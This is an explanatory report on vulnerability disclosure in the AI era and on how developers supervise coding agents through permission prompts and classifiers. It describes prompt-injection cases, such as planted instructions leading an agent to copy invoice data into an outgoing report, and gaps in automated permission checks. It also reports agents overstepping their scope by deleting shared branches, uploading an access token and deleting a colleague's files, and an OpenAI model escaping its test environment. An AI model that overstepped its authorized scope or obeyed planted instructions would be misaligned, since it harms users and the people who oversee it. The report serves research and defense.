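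The day before the announcement, a researcher at a security company had opened three reports. In one, the researcher described a flaw that could crash a program and asked for a CVE number and an expected patch date, but did not include a patch. Wellnhofer had fixed about 100 similar bugs and did not consider them critical. libxml2 appeared to have received about $11,000 in total funding, $10,000 of it from Google.

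Michael Catanzaro, who contributes to the related GNOME project, worried that attackers would exploit flaws that became public before they were fixed. He agreed that wealthy companies should help maintain the library, and said that otherwise the flaws would reach their deadlines and become public unfixed anyway. A 90-day embargo therefore helps users only if someone spends that time writing a fix.

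Wellnhofer answered that libxml2 had never been good enough for browsers and operating systems, and that companies should improve it or stop using it. The project's security notice, which *libxml2 video about its abandonment* reproduces, now advises against using the library for untrusted data. The warning is clear, but users of these products can't easily act on it.

A similar dispute followed in the autumn over FFmpeg, a largely volunteer-written program for playing and converting video. Its code is part of Chrome, Firefox and many other products. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in FFmpeg's code for a video format from a 1995 computer game. FFmpeg's developers fixed it but called the report "CVE slop," and asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to search hobbyists' code with AI and expect volunteers to fix the flaws (Rudra, 2025, *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports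 "CVE Slop"*). According to PiunikaWeb (2025), most of Google's reports to FFmpeg were of low or medium severity, and Google sent no patches.

FFmpeg's developers did have a lot of security work. In August 2025, Niedermayer (2025), one of those developers, counted 17 open vulnerabilities from Google's automated testing service OSS-Fuzz alone. He wrote that the steady stream of security issues was one reason version 8.0 was late. But the flaw is dangerous despite the game's age, because an attacker chooses which file to send and can pick a forgotten format that a program still opens.

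The dispute also involved a change that Google had made that July. Project Zero and Big Sleep now announce that they have reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. The announcement gives only the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). The 90-day deadline remains, and technical details stay secret until the usual time. Google says the announcement alerts people without showing attackers how to exploit the flaw.

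Google gave early notice mainly to help companies that build on other people's code. When a supplier fixes a flaw, these companies still have to add the fix to their own products, and they may not know that one is coming. Willis concedes that the policy could bring unwelcome attention to makers whose code nobody else builds on. Many products contain FFmpeg, so Google's reason for early notice applies to it, but the notice does not relieve the shortage of people to write the fix. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that the trial was still running in November 2026.

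The FFmpeg flaw was fixed, so the warning succeeded by the usual measure, a count of fixes. That count leaves out the other work that volunteers postpone and the risk that they quit. When Wellnhofer announced his new policy, he also stopped maintaining a second library, libxslt, and thought it unlikely that anyone would maintain it again. People who find flaws can reduce that risk by sending a patch or paying for the repair, and they can still set a deadline.

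### Flaws that don't stay secret

An embargo protects users only while nobody else knows about the flaw. At the old rediscovery rate of about 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds it during a 90-day embargo is 1.4%. Suppose AI raised the rate to 2% a day. The chance would then be 84% over 90 days and 13% over seven days. The 2% is invented, but it illustrates why a long embargo makes little sense if many people are running similar models on the same code.

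Lbath and colleagues report that three parties found the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in autumn 2026, and that attempts to exploit it began before the disclosure embargo ended.

Linux maintainers often see such collisions. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed that every security bug found by AI should be public. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, replied that this "would definitely help us a lot", though he had some reservations (Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*). The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people who find a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. It also tells them not to publish the reproducer, though they can offer it to the maintainers privately.

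The kernel's security team also keeps embargoes short, normally delaying the release of a finished fix by at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Tarreau had earlier argued for choosing the shortest embargo that at least one Linux distributor accepts and letting the others catch up (wtarreau (2025), in *Embargoes*). He said this always works, "because everyone can deal with emergencies." If he is right, makers ask for longer than they need out of habit.

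A public fix can end an embargo even without AI. In May 2026, the fix for a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag was visible in the public code while the flaw was still under embargo. According to Jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, a well-known security researcher linked to the change without explaining it. Someone using the name _SiCk then figured out the flaw, wrote a working attack and published it five days before the embargo was due to end.

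Madhavapeddy (2026), a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argues that AI agents can now find a bug from a rumor of it, without seeing the fix. After he and his colleagues shared a patch for discussion, his website began receiving probes for the type of flaw it fixed within about ten minutes (Willison, 2026). He also found that his own agents could find the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

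The ten-minute timing of the probe is weaker evidence than Madhavapeddy's test with his own agents. Automated programs constantly try this type of attack on websites, so the timing could be a coincidence, and a probe is not a successful break-in. The test is more worrying, although Madhavapeddy knew there was something to find and may have given his agents better hints than a rumor would.

If a vague hint is enough for an attacker to find a flaw, Google's early announcements carry some risk too. Naming only "macOS Frameworks" leaves an attacker a very large area to search, but naming a small library might reveal much more. Google Project Zero's claim that turning its reports into attacks takes substantial work is also less convincing now. Lbath and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model wrote browser attacks from public patches within hours.

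The US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities doesn't yet show attackers moving faster. Among vulnerabilities listed within 90 days of the publication of their public record, the median delay from publication to listing was two to five days in every year since 2022. The 2026 figures cover only records published up to mid-July, before Madhavapeddy's account, and a listing can come some time after the first attack.

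### Handling minor flaws in public

curl has given up secrecy for most of its vulnerabilities. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked finders to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, while high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg writes that the flood of reports was the only reason for the change. He doesn't expect each report to take less work, but hopes that more people will share it.

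Openness may also lead to better fixes. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, people use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the repairs. If they can do this before the release, curl may be able to fix everything at once. Stenberg (2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*) explains that maintainers label each report as awaiting assessment, and then as an ordinary bug, a low-severity vulnerability or a medium-severity one. Anyone can challenge the rating, and the maintainers will reconsider it if the case is convincing.

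In the 1990s, people who found security flaws used publicity to pressure software makers to fix them. The maintainers of curl and libxml2 have chosen publicity themselves, to make their own work less stressful. Curl's maintainers didn't need a threat, since they already tried to fix every real problem.

The main risk is that attackers get slightly more time to exploit these flaws. Stenberg admits this, and it is why he limits the policy to less serious ones. The details are public as soon as someone opens the issue, but curl sends the full record to the CVE database only when it releases the fixed version, perhaps several weeks later. Most automatic alerts depend on such databases. An attacker who watches curl's GitHub page can therefore learn of a flaw weeks before a developer who relies on alerts.

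## Do developers who know the risks of AI agents supervise them more carefully?

Developers who know the risks don't appear to supervise agents more carefully. In a 2026 survey, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving coding agents were more likely to approve the agents' actions without looking closely. The survey can't show why. Experiments suggest that most people stop reading permission prompts once they have seen enough of them. In August 2026, Anthropic began leaving most of these approval decisions to another AI model.

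### A warning that stops the work

A coding agent can do much of what the developer can on the same computer, including deleting files, installing packages, reading stored passwords and sending data over the internet. Anthropic makes one of the most widely used agents, Claude Code, and keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database.

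In these cases the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads (prompt injection).

A permission prompt is harder to judge than a code change because it stops the work until the developer answers. The developer has to predict what an action will do, often in the middle of other work, rather than reread a finished change. If the action leaks a password or deletes a file, the code the developer reviews later may not show it.

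Approval prompts often give developers too little information to predict what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a command that runs a script can look routine whatever the script contains.

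### The survey of 203 developers

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. They recruited the developers in August and September 2026 through social media and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

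About 73% of the developers (147 of 201) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as agents writing passwords into code. Of these, 70% (103 of 147) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who reported no incidents or concerns, 43% did (20 of 46).

Wu and colleagues express this difference as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. Among developers who knew of a problem, 103 often approved without close review and 44 did not, so the odds were about 2.3. Among the others, 20 did and 26 did not, so the odds were about 0.8. The odds ratio is therefore about 3, although the behavior was only 1.6 times as common among developers who knew of a problem (70% versus 43%).

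People who use agents a lot may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions without much thought. When the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey, the odds ratio fell only slightly, from 3.02 to 2.76, so these factors explain little of the gap. Starting from 43%, an odds ratio of 2.76 would give about 68%. The 95% confidence interval, 1.32 to 5.78, corresponds to anything from 50% to 82%, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

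Heavier use could still be the cause, because the survey didn't count prompts, and two people who have both used agents daily for a year may have answered very different numbers of them. Causation could also run the other way, if people who approve actions carelessly have more incidents of their own to report.

The answers are also self-reports, and a developer who knows the risks may call a quick glance careless when a less informed developer might call it a close review. And approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can be reasonable.

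The sample adds further uncertainty. The group without incidents or concerns had only 46 people, and the volunteers don't represent developers in general. To remove careless and fake answers, the researchers excluded responses that were finished too fast, which made up about two thirds of the social-media responses that had passed their first checks. This probably improved the data but may have removed some honest answers.

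The survey therefore gives no support to the idea that learning about incidents makes developers careful, which many public warnings about agents depend on, though it doesn't show that it makes them careless either. Two other results also fail to support the idea that awareness of risk leads to closer supervision. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure people reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. Those who were more worried about the risks were more likely to take some privacy measures, such as removing sensitive details from their requests, but no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access.

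Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully weren't clearly more careful about its actions either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the riskiest types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without close review.

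Some developers may instead supervise agents by watching the work and stepping in. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic's usage data show that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works well when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, but it is less useful when a single command deletes something in a second.

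### A test with planted commands

Developers' own accounts of how they handle permission requests are fairly reassuring. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, and 77% said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, but 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

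*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coding study that tested what people actually do. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester decided.

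Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

The testers probably did worse than they would have at work, because they were using a test environment and had no files or customers of their own to protect. In an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. If the same share of Anthropic's 910 failures had been due to the setting, people at work would have stopped about 53% of the commands, four times as many as in the test but still far fewer than the automatic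 check stopped.

Fatigue may not fully explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because the testers who had already answered more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Comparing the same testers early and late would separate the two explanations, but each tester saw only one dangerous command.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and wants customers to let it work longer without interruption. It published the study in the announcement that made automatic checking the default. The commands were clearly dangerous, which favors a program built to block them, and the announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the program would have stopped. These are good reasons to want an independent replication. But a sixfold difference is too large for modest bias to explain, and the testers' poor result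 agrees with older research by people who had nothing to gain from it.

A browser game provides weaker evidence. Its players had a short time to approve or deny an imaginary agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that, across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. Players missed only 12% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored credentials. They most often missed a command that ran a script with a harmless name, which 65% approved even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

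The players did much better than Anthropic's testers, which isn't surprising because about a third of the commands in the game were threats and the aim was to find them. The players were also anonymous and may not all have been developers, so we can't infer much about real work from their overall score. Comparing their scores across types of threat is more useful, since all the types appeared in the same game.

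Suspicion also led players to block safe commands. They blocked 45% of requests to clear out old build files, a routine step. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

### Why attention fades

Psychologists would expect the decline that Anthropic saw. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to show that activity in the visual processing areas falls sharply the second time people see a warning, and keeps falling after that. In a later experiment, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues found the same pattern across a five-day working week.

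In *Tuning out security warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people outside the laboratory for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings much less over time. The decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), from BYU Marriott School of Business, reports the improvement as 20%.

These results help explain why knowing the risks may not make developers supervise agents more carefully. Knowledge mostly helps people understand and believe a warning, but someone who no longer looks at warnings can't apply what they know.

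Some warnings remain effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through 7% of Firefox's malware warnings but 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty website certificates. The malware warnings were nearly always correct, while many certificate warnings resulted from harmless mistakes by the website's owner.

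People paid the least attention to the most common error in Chrome's certificate warnings. It caused 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through 82% of those, about half within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 18% of the warnings, and people clicked through 57% of those, taking about a second longer. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue, though people may also have learned that the common error was usually harmless.

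In data on browser warnings, technical skill didn't appear to make people more cautious. Linux users, who tend to be technically skilled, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. But Windows users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings more often than Linux users did, and operating system is only a rough guide to skill.

Permission prompts resemble the certificate warnings more than the malware warnings, because nearly all of them concern harmless actions. Ignoring them can therefore be reasonable, as with automatic alerts. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, a developer has to read for nearly three hours, on average, to find each dangerous command. Changing the look of the prompts might attract more attention, but it wouldn't reduce the reading time.

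Many developers have changed their settings so that they have fewer permission prompts to read. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off all permission checks or opted out of further prompts for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with all checks off.

### Why people read plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The 3% rate would be about right if 97% of the requests were acceptable, so it doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may also reject a plan because it would produce the wrong feature or an ugly design, not because they see a danger in it. But to reject two plans in five, they must be reading many of them.

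Plans have several advantages over prompts. They are much rarer, and they come before the work starts, when the developer is still thinking about the task. A plan describes the goal and the approach in ordinary language, while a prompt shows a single command. Correcting a plan also improves the result, whereas rejecting a command usually just delays the work.

Plans also address what developers care about most. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they asked for. Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command.

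A plan can't replace every later check, since an agent may depart from it or read planted instructions while carrying it out. But a permission prompt can include some of the same context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the auditor a report, which looks exactly like what the user wanted.

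The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| Information in the prompt | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
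| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More context was clearly associated with better decisions. The benefit of reorganizing the same facts is less certain. After adjustment, reorganizing them reduced wrong approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

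The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 100 prompts a day, a developer would spend 55 minutes answering them instead of 27. Few would keep that up, so longer prompts are practical only if an agent shows far fewer of them. The volunteers made only a dozen decisions, so the experiment can't show whether they would still read the longer prompts after a week.

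### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic's solution is to show very few approval prompts. On August 14, 2026, it began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12, but sessions run by scripts and those configured for US health-privacy rules still started with manual approval.

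In auto mode, Claude Code carries out low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing code inside the project, without review by the classifier, a separate AI model that checks the rest. The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about only the actions it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

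Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that an AI model judged seriously harmful, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The main objection is that auto mode moves trust from a tired person to a classifier that also makes mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He is more worried about prompt injection. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against the company's newest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent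 confirmation, and doubts that any classifier could recognize an instruction to run an ordinary-looking package that secretly steals data.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic called auto mode a poor substitute for careful human review of critical systems and still recommends that users check high-stakes changes themselves.

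Outside researchers found much higher miss rates for a subtler problem, agents doing more than they were authorized to do. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three agents routine tasks such as deleting old files or restarting services. Claude Code's automatic checks approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, compared with 80% for Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% for OpenAI's Codex. These figures aren't a fair ranking, because each product's checks were tested on its own agent's actions and the Claude Code figure comes from only 24 actions.

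Most of these misses came from missing information rather than a failure to recognize danger. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted but didn't say that only their own files could be removed. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved it. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the miss rate for these actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help.

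This supports part of the argument Wang, Li and Tian (2026) make in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They argue that people have to stay involved because only the user knows what they intended, and no model can supply information missing from the request. They also point out that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the model checking it. But they agree that approval prompts work badly, so their argument doesn't support returning to a prompt at every step.

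Stating the limits before work starts may be a better use of a developer's attention. When Yang and colleagues reran the operations tasks with the rules included, the agents proposed no actions outside the permitted scope in 384 runs. But the researchers already knew which rules mattered. A developer would have to think of them in advance, and the developers who didn't mention security in their first request to an AI assistant might not.

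People may also avoid committing themselves to firm rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant. Those who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. Those who first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%. The comparison is limited because not everyone was assigned to these groups at random. In the group that set rules, participants chose to have the assistant check with them each time for 114 of their 140 rules, and they then personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

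## How have the risks of AI agents been put to developers, and what persuaded them?

Public warnings about agents range from a memorable name to detailed incident reports, but nobody seems to have measured whether any changed what developers do. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI researchers, whose beliefs about AI risk changed more often than their work did. Warnings written for the agents themselves have had clearer effects.

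### Public warnings

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data, for example by emailing someone's AI assistant and asking it to forward password-reset messages.

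Readers can check their own setup for the three conditions and fix the problem by removing at least one. The word "lethal" exaggerates the harm, which is data theft. The pattern also leaves out other dangers, such as an agent deleting files by mistake.

Willison listed real products that had been open to this attack, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. Their makers had promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route the data left by. Those fixes came before his post, so they aren't evidence of its effect. He was more worried about people who combine tools themselves, because no vendor can fix their setups. Nobody has counted how many of these people changed anything. By September 2026 his blog had 30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", so he has returned to the subject often, but the number of posts doesn't measure how many developers took his advice.

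The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists more than 100 dos and don'ts for people who use coding agents. Many are specific, such as running the agent in a container (an isolated environment on the same computer) and giving it short-lived credentials. But a developer who spent five minutes on each item would need more than eight hours, and the list doesn't indicate which items matter most. OWASP reports no data on whether developers follow the advice.

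Some options carry a warning in their name, such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off Claude Code's permission prompts. Everyone who types the name sees the warning, at least until they save it in a shortcut. It doesn't deter everyone, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all checks off. It may still deter some people, but nobody seems to have compared it with a neutral name.

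OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs constantly on its owner's computer, drew warnings in early 2026, many of them about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that OpenClaw agents that join Moltbook download instructions from its server every 30 minutes and follow them. An agent with access to its owner's files would then have all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

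Riegler and Gautam rated Moltbook's risk "critical" after studying 19,802 posts, and Gal Nagli documented security holes in its infrastructure. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found leaked access keys in the posts. The network still gained 68,629 new agents in the week after February 8, up from 24,478 in the week before. Nobody recorded how many owners had read a warning or stayed away because of one, so this growth doesn't prove that the warnings failed.

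In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published reports of misbehavior by their own agents. Companies have little reason to invent such incidents, so developers may find these reports more believable than an outsider's warning. No study seems to have measured whether developers restricted their agents afterwards. The survey of 203 developers was too early to measure the effect of most of these reports.

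An account of one incident has at least been tested on the public. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups of American conservatives and liberals who heard about an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others. The consultancy concluded that a story linking today's problems to this incident and then to future catastrophes won support for safety rules in all the groups. It chose participants for their politics rather than their technical knowledge, and it measured their reactions to messages but didn't track what they did later.

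### What persuaded AI researchers

Most research on persuading technical people about the dangers of AI concerns the possibility that future systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. A developer's view of this risk does not determine how carefully they restrict an agent, and someone who takes it seriously may still give an agent full access to a laptop. The studies are still useful because their participants could judge technical arguments for themselves.

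In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety. They selected the researchers at random from authors at three major machine-learning conferences. Each researcher used seven-point scales to rate how much they liked each text or talk, agreed with it and found it informative.

Participants gave the highest average rating for liking, 5.7, to *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by Gates about other researchers' views came second with 5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Joe Carlsmith's more philosophical talk on AI systems that seek power came last. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked speculation and an emphasis on fear.

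In the online discussion of Gates and Burns' study, several readers objected that people can like a text without being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's posts barely mention the risk of catastrophe, so a researcher could enjoy them and carry on as before. Participants also knew who had written each piece and may have been rating the writers' reputations. They knew, too, that Gates had given one of the talks and had not yet paid them.

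An earlier set of interviews provides better evidence on whether people who change their minds also change what they do. In February and March 2022, Gates spent 40 to 60 minutes with each of 97 AI researchers, presenting arguments about the risks and discussing their objections. Five to six months later, 82 of the 86 researchers contacted answered follow-up questions by email, Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15%, about a dozen people, said it had led them to do something new at work. So at least seven in ten of those whose beliefs had changed had done nothing new at work as a result.

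Expressing interest didn't predict action either. None of the people who did something new had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. When researchers considered such work, they wanted to know which problems were close to their research and skills. Gates therefore recommends offering concrete projects instead of general philosophical ideas. The study had no control group, and the participants gave their answers to the person who had tried to persuade them, so even the 15% may be too high.

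Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared four texts by randomly assigning one to each of 111 participants, mostly academic machine-learning researchers. The first, by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, was about the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. The second was an emotional scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the third was an older warning about technology by Bill Joy. The fourth, for comparison, was a news article that didn't mention catastrophic risks.

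None of the texts significantly changed people's beliefs, though participants found Russell's the most convincing. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. Comparing two groups that small can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, nearly three times the average effect of fear appeals. The experiment therefore can't show whether an alarming text works slightly better or worse than a sober one.

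The survey also shows that agreeing a risk is real can mean little. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Field suggests that skeptics may be unfamiliar with safety research, because people who knew its concepts worried more. But the correlations were weak, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

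Kestin and Soares (2026) also measured only beliefs in a later study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed 89 people before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The experts may have heard the arguments before, and ten people are too few to show that such talks lower experts' estimates.

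Warnings may work without changing anyone's general view of AI. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a test of warnings that appeared while people used a chatbot. The users became more cautious about its answers, but their overall trust in AI stayed largely the same. If developers react similarly, a warning about one dangerous action could help even those who think the wider risks are exaggerated.

### How maintainers of agent tools responded

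The effect of warnings is easier to measure among developers who build tools for agents, because researchers can check whether a developer fixed the flaw. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside software. An MCP server provides tools for tasks such as fetching a web page or searching a database.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 of these servers. In 43 cases, input that an attacker could influence reached a sensitive operation, such as running a command. Maintainers responded as follows:

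| Response | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed as a high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Fixed as a low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Answered but didn't fix | 9 | 17.0% |
| No response | 3 | 5.7% |

Maintainers fixed 41 of the 53 vulnerabilities (77%), in an average of 37 days. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92 days when the researchers stopped collecting data. Including them raises the average wait to about 50 days, and the final figure will be higher because they were still unfixed. Four of the fixes left the flaw exploitable, so maintainers had solved only 37 cases (70%).

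Shi and colleagues call the response slow and inadequate, but 77% is far above the 14% of projects that fixed the copied web server code. An average fix changed about 204 lines of code, so the work wasn't trivial. However, the sample probably favors responsive maintainers, because most of the cases came from NIST's database, where many flaws appear only after a fix exists. Shi and colleagues also didn't compare different kinds of report, so their results can't show what persuaded the maintainers to act.

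### Warnings that agents read

An AI model reads a tool's description before deciding how to use the tool, so a developer can put a warning there. Shi and colleagues found security information in only 7% of 1,856 tool descriptions. They then tested four versions of the descriptions on GPT-4o, an older model, with 792 malicious requests. In a second test, the model also had to reconsider each planned action before carrying it out.

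| Warning in the description | Successful attacks | Successful attacks when the model also reconsidered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| General warning | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Specific warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Specific warning about the right type of flaw | 6.7% | 0.04% |

Specific warnings to the model worked better than general ones, even when they described the wrong flaw. A concrete reason for suspicion may have mattered more than an accurate diagnosis. Asking the model to reconsider worked better than any warning alone. But all the requests were malicious, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. Developers would also need to know how often the warnings stop legitimate work.

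Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested how security instructions in prompts affect whole applications. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built 100 web applications twice, once from an ordinary description and once with an added paragraph of concrete security requirements, such as hashing passwords with a strong method and hiding internal error messages from users. Automatic scanners then examined all 400 applications.

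| | Ordinary prompt | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| All scanner findings | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| High-severity findings in the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity findings in dependencies | 198 | 344 |
| Direct dependencies per application | About 3.1 | About 6.4 |

After adjustment for the type of application, the security paragraph reduced findings by 35% with Claude Code and 31% with Codex. But it also led the agents to install twice as many packages, sometimes for features nobody had requested. With the paragraph, 36 of 38 JavaScript applications whose descriptions didn't mention users or accounts included a login or session package, compared with 17 of 38 without it.

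Three packages accounted for all the high-severity findings from newly added dependencies. The 67 applications that used at least one of them averaged 5.1 such findings, while the 12 that used only safer alternatives had none. Naming the safer packages in the prompt might therefore prevent most of these findings, although Andročec didn't test this.

The experiment also can't show that the security wording caused the improvement. The paragraph made the prompt longer and the applications larger, and no group received an equally long paragraph about something else. The findings come from a scanner and haven't been confirmed as vulnerabilities. A similar instruction may help less with existing software, where earlier developers have already made many of the security decisions. Andročec cites a study in which hints about vulnerabilities didn't help agents that were adding features to existing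 projects.

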